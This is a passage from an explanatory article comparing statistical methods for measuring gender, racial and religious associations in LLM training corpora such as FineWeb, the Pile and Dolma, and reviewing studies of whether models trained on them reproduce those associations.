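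The scores for religion are hard to describe as "not strong". "Dating" has a difference score of 0.049 for "christian", the same as the word "christian" itself. For "jewish", the difference score of "dating" is about 70% of that of the word "jewish" itself. Penedo and colleagues do name the association between religion and "dating" as the most skewed they found.

Their conclusion makes more sense if "bias" means an attitude towards a group. A few prolific websites can create a very strong association between "jewish" and "dating" in a corpus that contains little prejudice. FineWeb may well contain little prejudice, but that is a claim about the content of its pages, which the scores alone can't support.

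## Other ways to score the same text

FineWeb's lists depend on both the text and the scoring formula. In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, TF-IDF gave "said" a high score even though "said" was no more common near "jewish" than anywhere else. Several other scores avoid this problem but have other weaknesses.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would if they were independent:

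PMI(*w*, *g*) = log₂( p(*w*, *g*) / (p(*w*) × p(*g*)) )

Here p(*w*) and p(*g*) are the shares of documents that contain the context word and the subgroup term, and p(*w*, *g*) is the share that contain both. In the invented corpus, 5% of documents contain "dating" and 2% contain "jewish", so 0.1% would contain both by chance. The actual share is 0.8%, eight times as high, so the PMI is log₂(8) = 3. "Said" appears with "jewish" exactly as often as it would by chance, so its PMI is log₂(1) = 0.

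"Synagogue", which TF-IDF ranked below "said", has the highest PMI, 5.64. That is an improvement, since the word never occurs without "jewish". But a misspelling that occurs once in the corpus, in a document that happens to contain "jewish", also has a PMI of 5.64. If 5,000 words occur in only one document each, we would expect about 100 of them to be in documents containing "jewish" by chance, and all 100 would rank above "dating".

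PMI is unstable for rare words. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out that PMI ignores the absolute amount of evidence, so one document out of one counts as much as 1,000 out of 1,000. Low scores have the same problem. A word in ten documents that is unrelated to "jewish" still has an 82% chance of missing all 20 "jewish" documents, which makes its PMI minus infinity. Analysts usually add a small number to every count, or replace all negative scores with zero (positive PMI).

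*A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) estimates the size of the errors with simulations. With a sample of 50,000, the average error was below 0.02 for medium- and high-frequency word pairs, but between 0.05 and 0.17 for pairs with a probability of about 1%. Most context words in a web corpus are much rarer than that. The random variation shrank with the square root of the sample size, so halving the variation takes four times as much text.

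Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log₂ p(*w*, *g*). The result ranges from −1, for words that never appear together, to 1, for words that always do, and zero still means independence.

| Context word | Documents in the corpus | Documents with "jewish" | PMI | Normalised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synagogue | 2 | 2 | 5.64 | 0.63 |
| a misspelling | 1 | 1 | 5.64 | 0.57 |
| dating | 50 | 8 | 3.00 | 0.43 |
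| said | 400 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Normalised PMI ranks "synagogue" above the misspelling, but still ranks the misspelling above "dating". PMI², which squares the joint count before taking the logarithm, ranks "dating" just above the misspelling, but no longer gives unrelated words a score of zero. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* tested both variants on standard sets of related words, and both did better than plain PMI. A version that accounts for statistical significance did better still on almost all of the sets. Anyone who uses PMI or normalised PMI on web text should also set a minimum count.

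### Comparing groups with PMI

To compare two groups, we can subtract one PMI from the other. The overall frequency of the context word then cancels out:

PMI(*w*, she) − PMI(*w*, he) = log( p(*w* | she) / p(*w* | he) )

Here p(*w* | she) is the share of the text around "she" that contains *w*. The result is the logarithm of a ratio between two rates, which removes the representation skew. In the earlier example, "plumber" was in 0.09% of the documents with "man" and 0.02% of those with "woman". The ratio is 4.5, and it would stay at 4.5 if the corpus had ten times as many documents with "man" and the same share of them contained "plumber".

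*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* uses this score to find words in the Pile that are not tied to either gender. It accepts words that score between −0.263 and 0.263. There are about 21,700 of them, including "time", "good" and "work". If the logarithm is natural, a word at either limit is about 30% more common near one pronoun than near the other. "Dormitory" and "baths" are near the female limit, and "decision" and "motivational" are near the male one. The paper scores a sentence by its most gendered word. With a limit of 0.65, which allows nearly a twofold difference, only 26% of the sentences in Winobias, a widely used bias test about occupations, would qualify.

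The subtraction only works for two groups. For larger sets, Udagawa and colleagues take the probability that a word occurs in a sentence with a given term and divide it by the average probability across all terms in the class. FineWeb's difference score is similar but subtracts the average instead. Whether the score divides or subtracts matters a lot for rarer words. In the earlier hypothetical case, "terrorism" had about the same difference score for "muslim" as "sex" did, but its TF-IDF for "muslim" would be 3.9 times the average, compared with 1.5 times for "sex". Dividing would also cancel out IDF, apart from its effect on length scaling.

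Ratios bring back the problem of rare words, so Udagawa and colleagues scored only words that are among the 20,000 most frequent for every term in the class. This excludes misspellings, but also any insult that writers use for only one group.

### Putting an interval on a ratio

A minimum count is a crude remedy, because a word just above it is still much less certain than a common one. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, show that the difference between two PMIs is close to a log odds ratio, a quantity with a well-known standard error. For a context word that occurs *a* times near one group's terms and *b* times near the other's, the version that Valentini and colleagues give is approximately

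SE = √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

provided that the word makes up only a small part of the text around each group. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For "plumber", with 900 "man" documents and 100 "woman" documents, the ratio is 4.5. Its natural logarithm is 1.50, with a standard error of 0.105, so the interval for the ratio runs from 3.7 to 5.5. In a corpus one hundredth of the size, the counts would be 9 and 1. The ratio would still be 4.5, but the interval would run from 0.6 to 36, so we couldn't be sure that "plumber" leans male.

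Valentini and colleagues computed the score on 1.2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with eight words for each gender. "Nurse" scored 1.32, meaning it is about 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones. Most readers can understand that ratio without training, unlike a difference of 0.007 in TF-IDF. The scores for occupations correlated at 0.69 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the US, compared with 0.70 for each of two methods based on word embeddings.

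The methods differed far more on statistical significance. Studies with embeddings often shuffle the gendered words between the two lists and check how often the shuffled lists give an equally large result. When Valentini and colleagues did this for a set of names that both women and men have, only one name had a score significantly different from zero, while most did with the standard error above. Shuffling measures how much a result depends on the choice of gendered words, and the test has little power with eight words per list. With one word per group, as in FineWeb, shuffling is impossible.

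The PMI score is also less affected by word frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) found no clear link between the score and how common the context word is, although the score leans slightly male at all frequencies. But results for rare words are still uncertain. "Nurture" has a significant gender bias in Wikipedia, while its rarer synonym "nourish" does not, and we can't tell whether "nourish" is neutral or has too few examples to detect a bias. Valentini and colleagues advise pooling synonyms and word forms.

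### Filling in missing pairs

Many related words never appear close together, even in a large corpus. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2021) estimates how strongly such words are associated using word2vec, a program that makes word embeddings. Word2vec learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. In training, it adjusts them to separate pairs of words that occur near each other in the corpus from random pairs. The smoothed co-occurrence score is the resulting estimate of how likely a pair is to be real, and Rekabsaz and colleagues average it over 28 words for each gender.

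Researchers more often measure the similarity between two words' embeddings, but this includes indirect links between the words. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that the similarity between "nurse" and female words depends partly on shared neighbours such as "midwife" and "matron", and that "commanded" contributes to the male association of "captain". Their smoothed score leaves out such links. They compared scores from several methods with the share of women in 96 occupations in US census data. The correlation was 0.62 for plain PMI, 0.64 for positive PMI, 0.65 for the best word2vec embedding similarity and 0.70 for the smoothed score.

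These differences are small, and a higher correlation doesn't prove that a score describes the text more accurately. If a corpus understates how many women are engineers, an accurate score should differ from the census. Smoothing also makes results harder to check, because a pair can get a high score even if no sentence contains both words.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, wanted to find the words that separate Democrats' speeches from Republicans' in the US Senate. Their method works equally well for the text around two subgroup terms. It adds some imaginary occurrences of each word to both texts before comparing them, usually in proportion to the word's frequency in a larger background corpus. These additions are the prior. Suppose a word occurs *a* times among the *A* words of one text and *b* times among the *B* words of the other. If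 α is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word and α₀ the total for all words, the score is

δ = log( (*a* + α) / (*A* + α₀ − *a* − α) ) − log( (*b* + α) / (*B* + α₀ − *b* − α) )

Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, √(1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α)), gives a z-score. A z-score above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the word were equally common in both texts.

Suppose each text has a million words, and the prior adds 10,000 imaginary words to each. A rare word that appears once per million words in the background corpus then has an α of 0.01, and a common word that appears 250 times per million has an α of 2.5.

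| Word | Count in text A | Count in text B | δ | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 3 | 0 | 5.71 | 10.02 | 0.6 |
| Common | 300 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 4.4 |

The rare word has a much larger δ, but its z-score is close to zero because three occurrences are hardly any evidence. The common word is only 1.5 times as frequent in text A, yet its z-score is well above 2. An analyst who ranks words by z-score therefore doesn't need a separate minimum count.

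However, z-scores grow with the size of the corpus. With 100 times as much text and the same proportions, the common word's z-score would be about 44. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, a ranking by z-score would favour common words with slight skews over rarer words with strong ones. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent, so a single page that repeats a word 300 times could put that word at the top of the ranking. Counting each word at most once per document would prevent this. For a category with more than two terms, the analyst can compare each term's text with the combined text for the others, though the most common term will then dominate the comparison.

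### The Pile's score

Gao and colleagues scored adjectives and adverbs in the Pile by taking the difference between each word's rates of co-occurrence with "he" and "she", then multiplying it by the square root of the word's frequency. This works much like dividing by a standard error, since random variation in a rate shrinks with the square root of the count. Suppose the rate is the share of a word's occurrences near each pronoun. A word that occurs three times, always near "he", would score 1 × √3 = 1.7. A word with 6,000 occurrences near "he" and 4,000 near "she" would score 0.2 × √10,000 = 20.

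On that reading, the score favors the more common pronoun, a flaw the PMI difference avoids. If "he" is twice as common as "she", a word with no gender association will occur near "he" twice as often, and the score will count it as male. This could explain why the 15 most male words include "such", "major" and "great". But Gao and colleagues describe the calculation only in words, so they may have measured the rates in a way that corrects for this.

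The male list also contains "military", "criminal", "guilty" and "offensive", and the female list "little", "married", "sexual", "happy" and "emotional". These are closer to familiar stereotypes than the words in FineWeb's gender tables, probably in part because Gao and colleagues kept only words that can describe a person and counted co-occurrences only within sentences. The list for "muslim" includes "radical", "bad" and "guilty". FineWeb's list has nothing comparable, but its apparent cutoff may have left out such words.

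Some of the Pile's results are clearly noise. The top three words for "buddhist" are the Java keywords "static", "final" and "private", and the list also includes "udisplaycontext". The Pile contains 95 GiB of code from GitHub, and these words most likely come from software that handles the Buddhist calendar. The top word for "christian" is "adrian", another first name.

### Distance from an even split

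Total variation distance measures how far one set of proportions is from another. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For two groups and an even reference split, it is the distance between either group's share and 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

*How far can bias go?* applied this measure to the male and female words in Dolma's sentences about 220 occupations. The average was 0.25, the same as if every occupation had a 75-to-25 split. Construction scored 0.37 and computing 0.32, while healthcare support scored 0.01 and cleaning 0.02. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words.

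This summarizes many occupations well in one number, but it hides the direction of the skew. "Homemaker", with 85% female words, has a distance of 0.35, and so would an occupation with 85% male words. Using an even split as the baseline also mixes how often each gender appears in the text with how strongly it is associated with an occupation. If "plumber" had been equally common in the "man" and "woman" documents of the invented corpus, it would still have a distance of 0.17, because there are twice as many documents about men. The same effect can hide a skew. Women hold most healthcare support jobs in the US, so a score of 0.01 means they have a smaller share of these jobs in the text than in reality. The study attributes the low scores in mostly female sectors to the general shortage of women in the data.

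### Error bars without a formula

FineWeb's difference score has no simple standard error, but a permutation test works for any score. Suppose "dating" appears in eight of 20 "jewish" documents and two of 20 "hindu" ones. We pool the 40 documents, split them randomly into two groups of 20, and recalculate the difference. We repeat this thousands of times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. This happens in about 6.5% of the splits, so eight against two is weak evidence. With 80 of 200 against 20 of 200, it would almost never happen.

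A bootstrap, the resampling of pages suggested earlier for FineWeb's scores, estimates how much the score would vary in another sample of similar text, whereas a permutation test estimates what the score would be if the groups were the same. The middle 95% of the bootstrap's recalculated scores can serve as an interval. Both methods should keep all the pages of a website together.

Testing every word in the vocabulary also produces false positives. If an analyst tests 50,000 words at the usual 5% level, about 2,500 will appear significant even if none has any association. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a word needs a p-value (the probability of such a large result by chance) below one in a million. "Dating" is in eight of the 20 "jewish" documents, when we would expect it in one. The probability of that is about two in a million,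 so the word would fail the test even though the association is almost certainly real.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Valentini and colleagues used, is less strict. It allows some false results but limits their expected share among the words that pass. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank divided by *m*, times 5%. The word with that p-value and all the words before it pass. With 50,000 words, "dating" would pass if at least one other word had an equally low p-value. A permutation test would need millions of shuffles to measure p-values this small, so an exact formula is more practical for simple counts.

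For common terms in the full FineWeb sample, the opposite problem is more likely, because many differences too small to matter will be statistically significant. For "man" and "woman", publishing the ratio and its interval would be more informative than reporting significance.

### How the text speaks about the group

None of these scores depends on what a sentence claims. The sentences "Any Muslim could be a terrorist," "It is slander to call every Muslim a terrorist" and "The terrorist shot a Muslim shopkeeper" each add one co-occurrence of "muslim" and "terrorist". The first demeans Muslims, the second defends them, and the third reports an attack on one.

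The problem affects published results too. In the Pile, "unarmed" is the word most strongly associated with phrases like "black man". The association probably comes from news about police shootings, much of which is critical of the police. Gao and colleagues also found that "religious" often occurs with "atheist", and attributed this to the kind of conversation in which "atheist" comes up.

Sentiment analysis is the simplest attempt to measure tone. Gao and colleagues used a dictionary of positive and negative word ratings to score the words near each group's terms, then averaged the scores. They found no significant difference between "he" and "she". Among the religion terms, "Buddhist" had the highest average, followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "Atheist", "Muslim" and "Jew". The averages for the race terms were all negative.

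| Phrases for | Average sentiment of nearby words |
|---|---|
| Hispanic people | −0.024 |
| Asian people | −0.028 |
| White people | −0.114 |
| Black people | −0.148 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that news reports often describe suspects with phrases like "asian man", which would lower the average for every group. They also suggest that the result for "Jew" may reflect its use as an insult. But pages commemorating the Holocaust would also lower the average, because they contain words like "murder" and "death". Using "Jew" rather than "Jewish" may matter too. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the text around "Jewish" in C4 was positive more often than the text around "Arab" (about 73% against 66%).

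Regard is a better measure here because it concerns how a text portrays the person rather than the text's overall tone. The sentence about the shopkeeper has negative sentiment but neutral regard for Muslims. Udagawa and colleagues at IBM added a regard classifier to their filter for group mentions. They used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to label Common Crawl sentences as positive, neutral or negative towards the person, and trained a small model to reproduce its labels. They then analysed up to 100,000 sentences for each term.

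Their final score combines regard with frequency by taking the smaller of two ratios. The first is the frequency ratio described above. The second is the share of sentences with a given regard label divided by one third, the average share across the three labels. Suppose "supremacist" is five times as common near "white" as near the average race term, and 80% of the sentences with both words are negative. The ratios are 5 and 2.4, so the negative score is 2.4. A word gets a high negative score only if it is both typical of the group and mostly found in negative sentences.

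The results are easier to interpret than a ranking by frequency alone, where the top words for "arab" are mostly names of places and nationalities, such as "palestinian" and "syrian". When the score also includes regard, "terrorist" and "bomb" appear on the negative list and "generosity" and "hospitality" on the positive one. Udagawa and colleagues also compared their lists for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, a collection of common stereotypes. The top 500 words by frequency contained 25% of SeeGULL's negative stereotypes, and the top 500 by the combined score contained 47%.

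In the race and ethnicity class, "white" had the largest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. This does not show that the web is most hostile to white people, because writers often leave whiteness unmentioned unless race is the subject. The classifier's instructions also count illegal acts as negative regard, so a factual report of an assault by three white men is scored as negative. The negative list for "black" includes "shot", "fatally" and "cops", which suggests that the classifier sometimes scores sympathy for a victim as negative regard.

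### Errors in the classifiers

The regard classifier's F1 score was 0.91 over all sentences and 0.82 when each label counts equally. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms. The lower score suggests that the classifier does worse on the less common labels. Two Mixtral models supplied the labels treated as correct in the test, so these scores measure how well the classifier imitates Mixtral, not how often people would agree with it.

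Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may themselves be biased. If Mixtral learned from web text that Arabs are often the subject of bad news, it might label ambiguous sentences about them as negative, and part of the measured skew would then come from the classifier. One way to check is to replace "Arab" with other group terms in the same sentences and see whether the labels change. Another, which the researchers recommend, is to collect labels from a varied group of people or models.

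Simpler tools make cruder mistakes. Gao and colleagues had to limit their profanity check to English because the program flagged "die", a German word for "the". But dictionary ratings are easy to inspect, while discovering that a classifier treats two groups differently can take thousands of test sentences.

For a corpus like FineWeb, a sensible approach would be to find candidate words with the PMI difference or log-odds, then use regard labels and have people read a few hundred passages to find out what the associations mean.

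| Score | What it compares | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF difference score | A word's weight near one term with its average near all terms in the category | No natural unit, and other terms change the result | Getting a quick picture of topics |
| PMI | Actual co-occurrence with what chance predicts | Rare words come out on top | Finding words tied to one term, with a minimum count |
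| Normalised PMI | The same, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Still favours rare words | Comparing pairs of different frequency |
| PMI difference | A word's rates near two groups | Zero counts, and blind to words tied to both groups | Reporting a skew as a ratio with an interval |
| Smoothed co-occurrence | Estimated chances that word pairs are real | Hard to trace back to sentences | Small corpora with many missing pairs |
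| Log-odds with a prior | A word's odds in two texts, relative to the uncertainty | Grows with corpus size | Ranking words when counts vary widely |
| The Pile's score | Rates near "he" and "she", weighted by frequency | May count representation as association | Making a rough list of common descriptive words |
| Total variation distance | Group shares with an even split | Hides the direction of the skew | Summarising many occupations |
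| Sentiment | The tone of words near each term | Confuses sad subjects with hostility | Finding text to read more closely |
| Regard | How sentences portray members of each group | Inherits the classifier's biases | Separating harmful associations from harmless ones |

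## Whether models repeat the associations in their training text

Scoring the words that appear near mentions of a group helps predict how a model will behave only if the model learns those associations. Testing this requires a corpus, a model trained on it, and a measure of bias that works on both. The studies closest to this design find that models reproduce much of the link between gender and occupation in their training data. The evidence on race is weak, and these studies don't cover religion or age. None of them used FineWeb or TF-IDF, so we don't know whether a model trained on FineWeb would link "jewish" to "dating".

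A model's text can match its training corpus in the pattern of associations, in their level, or in both. Suppose women make up 10% of the plumbers, 30% of the lawyers and 50% of the teachers in a corpus, but 0%, 20% and 40% in the text a model writes. The pattern across occupations is the same, so the correlation is perfect, even though each of the model's figures is ten percentage points lower. Researchers therefore have to compare the levels as well.

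### Gender and occupation

*How far can bias go?* made both comparisons for Dolma and OLMo 7B. The researchers gave the base model 23 openings for each of the 220 occupations, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". Thirteen openings were neutral, five flattering and five unflattering. The researchers generated 50 texts per opening under each of four sampling settings. They did the same with two post-trained versions of the model, for a total of over 3 million texts. They classed a text as male or female only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender, and discarded the rest.

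Women were rare in texts about construction and made up about half of the people in texts about healthcare support, both in the base model's output and in Dolma. The paper describes the correlation between the two sets of percentages as strong for every type of opening and every sampling setting.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to find the people in 400 million captioned images from Common Crawl and label their apparent gender. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the images whose captions contained the word, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women.

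The researchers compared these shares with gender associations in two kinds of model. CLIP models represent images and text as comparable lists of numbers, so the researchers could measure whether a word was closer to pictures of women or of men. In a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, this measure had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84 with the shares in the data, depending on the test pictures. The researchers also prompted two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, for pictures of each category. The share of women in these pictures had a correlation of 0.80 with the shares in the data.

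Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage is R², the square of the correlation, which measures how much of the variation between words a straight line can account for. It does not mean that 60 to 70% of the bias came from the data, because R² would stay the same if a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount.

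Sampling error accounts for some of the remaining 30 to 40% of the variance. The researchers included words with as few as 100 captions, and a share based on 100 images has a standard error of up to five percentage points. Errors of that size lower R² even if a model has learned the data perfectly. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white. The tools labelled about 28% of the people in the dataset as white, four times as many as the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half. The test therefore had little chance of detecting a link, and models may still repeat the racial associations in their training text.

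### Amplification in the base model

Texts generated by OLMo's base model followed the same pattern as Dolma but mentioned women less often. Averaged over the occupations, women's share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's texts than in the corpus. It fell most in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and rose only in cleaning. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's texts.

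*How far can bias go?* concludes that the base model amplifies the bias in its training data. However, the study measured gender differently in the training data and the model's output. In Dolma, it counted every gendered word in a sentence with the occupation. For the model, it classified whole texts and dropped the mixed ones, which can by itself lower women's share. Suppose every text mentions two people, and each has an independent 30% chance of being a woman. Both are women in 9% of texts, and both are men in 49%. Once the mixed texts are dropped, only 16% of the remaining texts are about women, although women were 30% of the people the model wrote about.

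The gendered words may also refer to different people in Dolma than in the model's texts. In a sentence about a doctor on a web page, "she" could easily be the patient, while in a text that opens with "The doctor is", the first pronoun probably refers to the doctor. This could explain part of why women's share for healthcare practitioners fell from about 41% in Dolma to 29% in the model's texts.

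Sampling can also add to a skew. One of the four settings used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If a model gives "he" a 70% probability and "she" 30%, this setting changes them to 77% and 23%. The study found that the type of opening and the sampling setting had little practical effect, explaining less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But occupations differ so much that a real effect could look small on this measure. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points across all the results, a seven-point drop in one of the four settings would explain only about 2% of the variation.

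The base model therefore seems to repeat Dolma's pattern, but how much it amplifies that pattern is uncertain. Classifying Dolma's documents the same way as the model's texts would give a fairer estimate.

### Diseases in the text, the model and the population

With occupations, it is hard to tell whether a model's output reflects its training text or the actual workforce. Women, for example, are rare among plumbers in all three. Diseases can separate these possibilities, because text about a disease often misrepresents who has it.

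In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups occurred near 89 diseases in the Pile. They tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained on the Pile alone. They put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group]", and ranked the groups for each disease by the likelihood the model assigned to the sentences. They also had rates from US health surveys for 15 diseases.

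They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table combines their results with a comparison of the counts and rates they published.

| Comparison | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile and the models trained on it | Some agreement, weaker in larger models | Usually poor for the top group, but both put Pacific Islanders last |
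| The models and real rates | Tau near zero | Tau near zero |
| The Pile and real rates | Same order of men and women for 11 of 15 diseases | Same top group for 1 of 15 diseases |

The 11 matches between the Pile and real rates are only two more than always ranking men first would have given. For race, white people rank first in the Pile for all 15 diseases. In the survey data, they rank first only for heart attacks, while Indigenous people rank first for ten diseases.

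The models' gender rankings were closer to those in the Pile than to real disease rates, which is evidence that the rankings came from the training text. For race, the models usually ranked Black or white people first. They ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas in the Pile, Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases.

But these rankings combine how often a group is mentioned with how closely it is associated with a disease. Chen and colleagues used raw counts, so a group mentioned often in the Pile will rank high for almost any disease. The model scores have the same problem, because a sentence ending in a common word is more likely whatever the disease. Llama 3 70B, which they tested separately, ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases. Mistral 7B ranked women first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and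 men first for all 89 in French. Such rankings probably depend more on the words for the groups than on the diseases.

Comparing ratios across diseases corrects for how common each group's terms are overall. Near "covid-19", terms for white people are 2.1 times as common in the Pile as terms for Black people, compared with 1.5 times for asthma. But the real covid-19 rate was 2.2 times as high among Black Americans as among white Americans. Across the 15 diseases, the rank correlation between the white-to-Black ratio in the Pile and the ratio of real rates is about −0.27, which could easily be chance. The Pile therefore seems a poor guide to racial differences in disease even after this correction.

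The counts for "white" also include phrases like "white blood cells", which are common in text about many diseases. Chen and colleagues tried software that could separate these uses from references to race, but it was too slow for the whole corpus. In the templates, "white patients" can only refer to race. Part of the poor agreement on race may therefore come from errors in the count rather than from the models failing to learn the text.

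### After post-training

Most people use models that have been trained further on instructions and preferences, which can considerably change how closely the models' associations match those in the corpus. *How far can bias go?* tested OLMo after supervised training on example answers, and again after training on people's or models' preferences between answers.

| Text | Average distance from an even split | Women's share compared with Dolma |
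|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model | 0.35 | 8.5 points lower |
| After supervised training | 0.21 | 10.5 points higher |
| After preference training | 0.25 | 27.1 points higher |

The final model was as far from an even split between men and women as Dolma, but it over-represented women in most occupations. Its correlation with Dolma was also weaker, described in the paper as moderate to low. Women's share rose by about 51 percentage points in engineering but only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Although women appeared far more often in the model's texts, the texts still followed some familiar divisions between men's and women's jobs.

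The post-training data may explain why the model over-represents women. In the supervised examples, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, a more even balance than in Dolma. In the preference data, the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Neither dataset favours women overall, so a model that simply copied them would not over-represent women. But preference training rewards the difference between accepted and rejected answers, so it may have pushed the model further towards women than either dataset.

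The prompts could also explain the result, because the researchers used different ones for the post-trained models. These models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber" instead of completing "The plumber works". A model might choose a woman more often when asked to invent a person.

The disease study helps here because Chen and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same sentences. The base version of Llama 2 70B ranked women first for 53 of 89 diseases. This rose to 67 after supervised training and to 79 after preference training on UltraFeedback, the collection of preferences also used for OLMo. For Mistral 7B, the count fell from 42 to 38 after supervised training and then rose to 54. Post-training therefore probably shifts some models towards women, but the 27-point rise in OLMo may be partly due to the prompts.

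None of the post-training methods consistently brought the disease rankings closer to real rates. A corpus analysis like FineWeb's is therefore better suited to predicting a base model's associations than those of an assistant built from it.

### Preferences that word counts don't predict

If models only repeated associations from their corpus, they would show little gender bias on sentences without gendered associations. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* tested this with 28 models. The researchers had ChatGPT write sentences around words associated with neither gender in the Pile, and made two versions of each, differing only in pronouns. A model counted as having no preference if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

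Depending on the model, this was true of only 9 to 41% of the sentences. For the pair "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here", 22 of the 28 models gave the male version a higher probability. Removing sentences with more strongly gendered words barely helped, raising the score on the shortest sentences by at most 1.3 percentage points.

A possible reply is that "he" is more common than "she" overall. The PMI difference used to choose the words corrects for this skew, but a model still learns it. If "he" is twice as common as "she", a model that reproduced the corpus's word frequencies exactly would make the "he" version of a neutral sentence twice as likely. That exceeds the 1.65 limit, so the model would fail the test on every sentence without having learned any association between the pronouns and the other words.

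"He" is probably more common than "she" in the Pile. About 66% of the Pile's words occur near "he" at least once, compared with 44% near "she", although part of the gap may come from Spanish text, where "he" is a verb. If frequency alone explained which pronoun models favour, models trained on the Pile should favour "he" throughout. The next table shows the percentage of sentences where a model favoured "she" minus the percentage where it favoured "he", excluding the more strongly gendered sentences.

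| Model | Shortest new sentences | Winobias |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile | +21 | −55 |
| GPT-J, trained on the Pile | +13 | −45 |
| OPT 6.7B, trained partly on the Pile | −51 | −62 |
| OLMo 7B, trained on Dolma | +48 | −72 |

All the models favoured "he" on Winobias, the test about occupations, but Pythia 12B and GPT-J favoured "she" on the new sentences. The greater frequency of "he" may therefore explain some of the low scores, but not all of them.

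The pronoun's position may matter. It is typically the first word in the shortest new sentences, while in Winobias it typically comes about nine words later, after an occupation. Small associations can also add up. The test scores a sentence by its most gendered word, but if six nearly neutral words are each 10% more common near "he", their combined effect could favour "he" by a factor of about 1.8, which would be enough to fail.

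Neither point explains why models trained on the same corpus differ. Across the seven Pythia models, the share of the shortest sentences that showed no preference ranged from 12% to 31%, with no clear trend by model size. In the same table, OLMo 7B favored "she" by a wide margin on one set of sentences and "he" by a wide margin on the other. Its tendency to write about men at work is therefore not a general preference for men, and a single test can give a misleading picture of a model's bias.

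### Hospital notes

The strongest claim that models do not inherit associations from their training text concerns medical records, not web text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a model that predicts missing words in a sentence and was trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how they changed the probability of words like "agitated", "refused" and "requested", using white men as the reference group.

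Soetan then compared each significant change with how often the word occurred in notes on patients of that race. Of the 32 significant changes, 21 went in the opposite direction to the notes. "Requested", for example, occurred 8.5 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 4.5 times in notes on white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability when the sentence described a Black patient. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself and calls this amplification. However, reversing an association is not amplifying it, and there are other explanations for the mismatch.

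One possibility is that the model learned the associations from other text. ClinicalBERT's developers started with BERT, which had already been trained on Wikipedia and books, and trained it further on the hospital notes. Its associations with words like "Black" may come more from the earlier text, especially if clinicians rarely wrote such descriptions in their notes. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the notes but doesn't test the original BERT on the same sentences. The hospital notes would be an unlikely source if BERT showed the same associations, and a more plausible one if it didn't.

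The corpus figures also depend on information that the model may never have had. The patients' race came from hospital admission records, not from the notes. A note can be about a Black patient without saying so, and a model trained only on the text cannot learn to associate "requested" with a race that the text doesn't mention. A co-occurrence count would have included only notes that state the patient's race.

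The counts appear to be very small. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000, as we would expect if the count covered only about 2,100 words. "Agitated" has a rate of zero for Asian patients, but at the rate for white patients we would expect only one occurrence in so little text. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other higher for white patients.

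The published tables list 17 of the 32 findings, and 13 of these contradict the published rates. Seven of the 13 depend on rates that are within about 5% of each other or on a rate of zero. The other six, which concern "refused", "requested" and "declined", are more solid. The overall result of 21 out of 32 is not clearly different from chance, since 32 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The audit shows that the model's associations don't closely match these counts, but not that they came from something other than the training text.

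### Why a correlation across words can mislead

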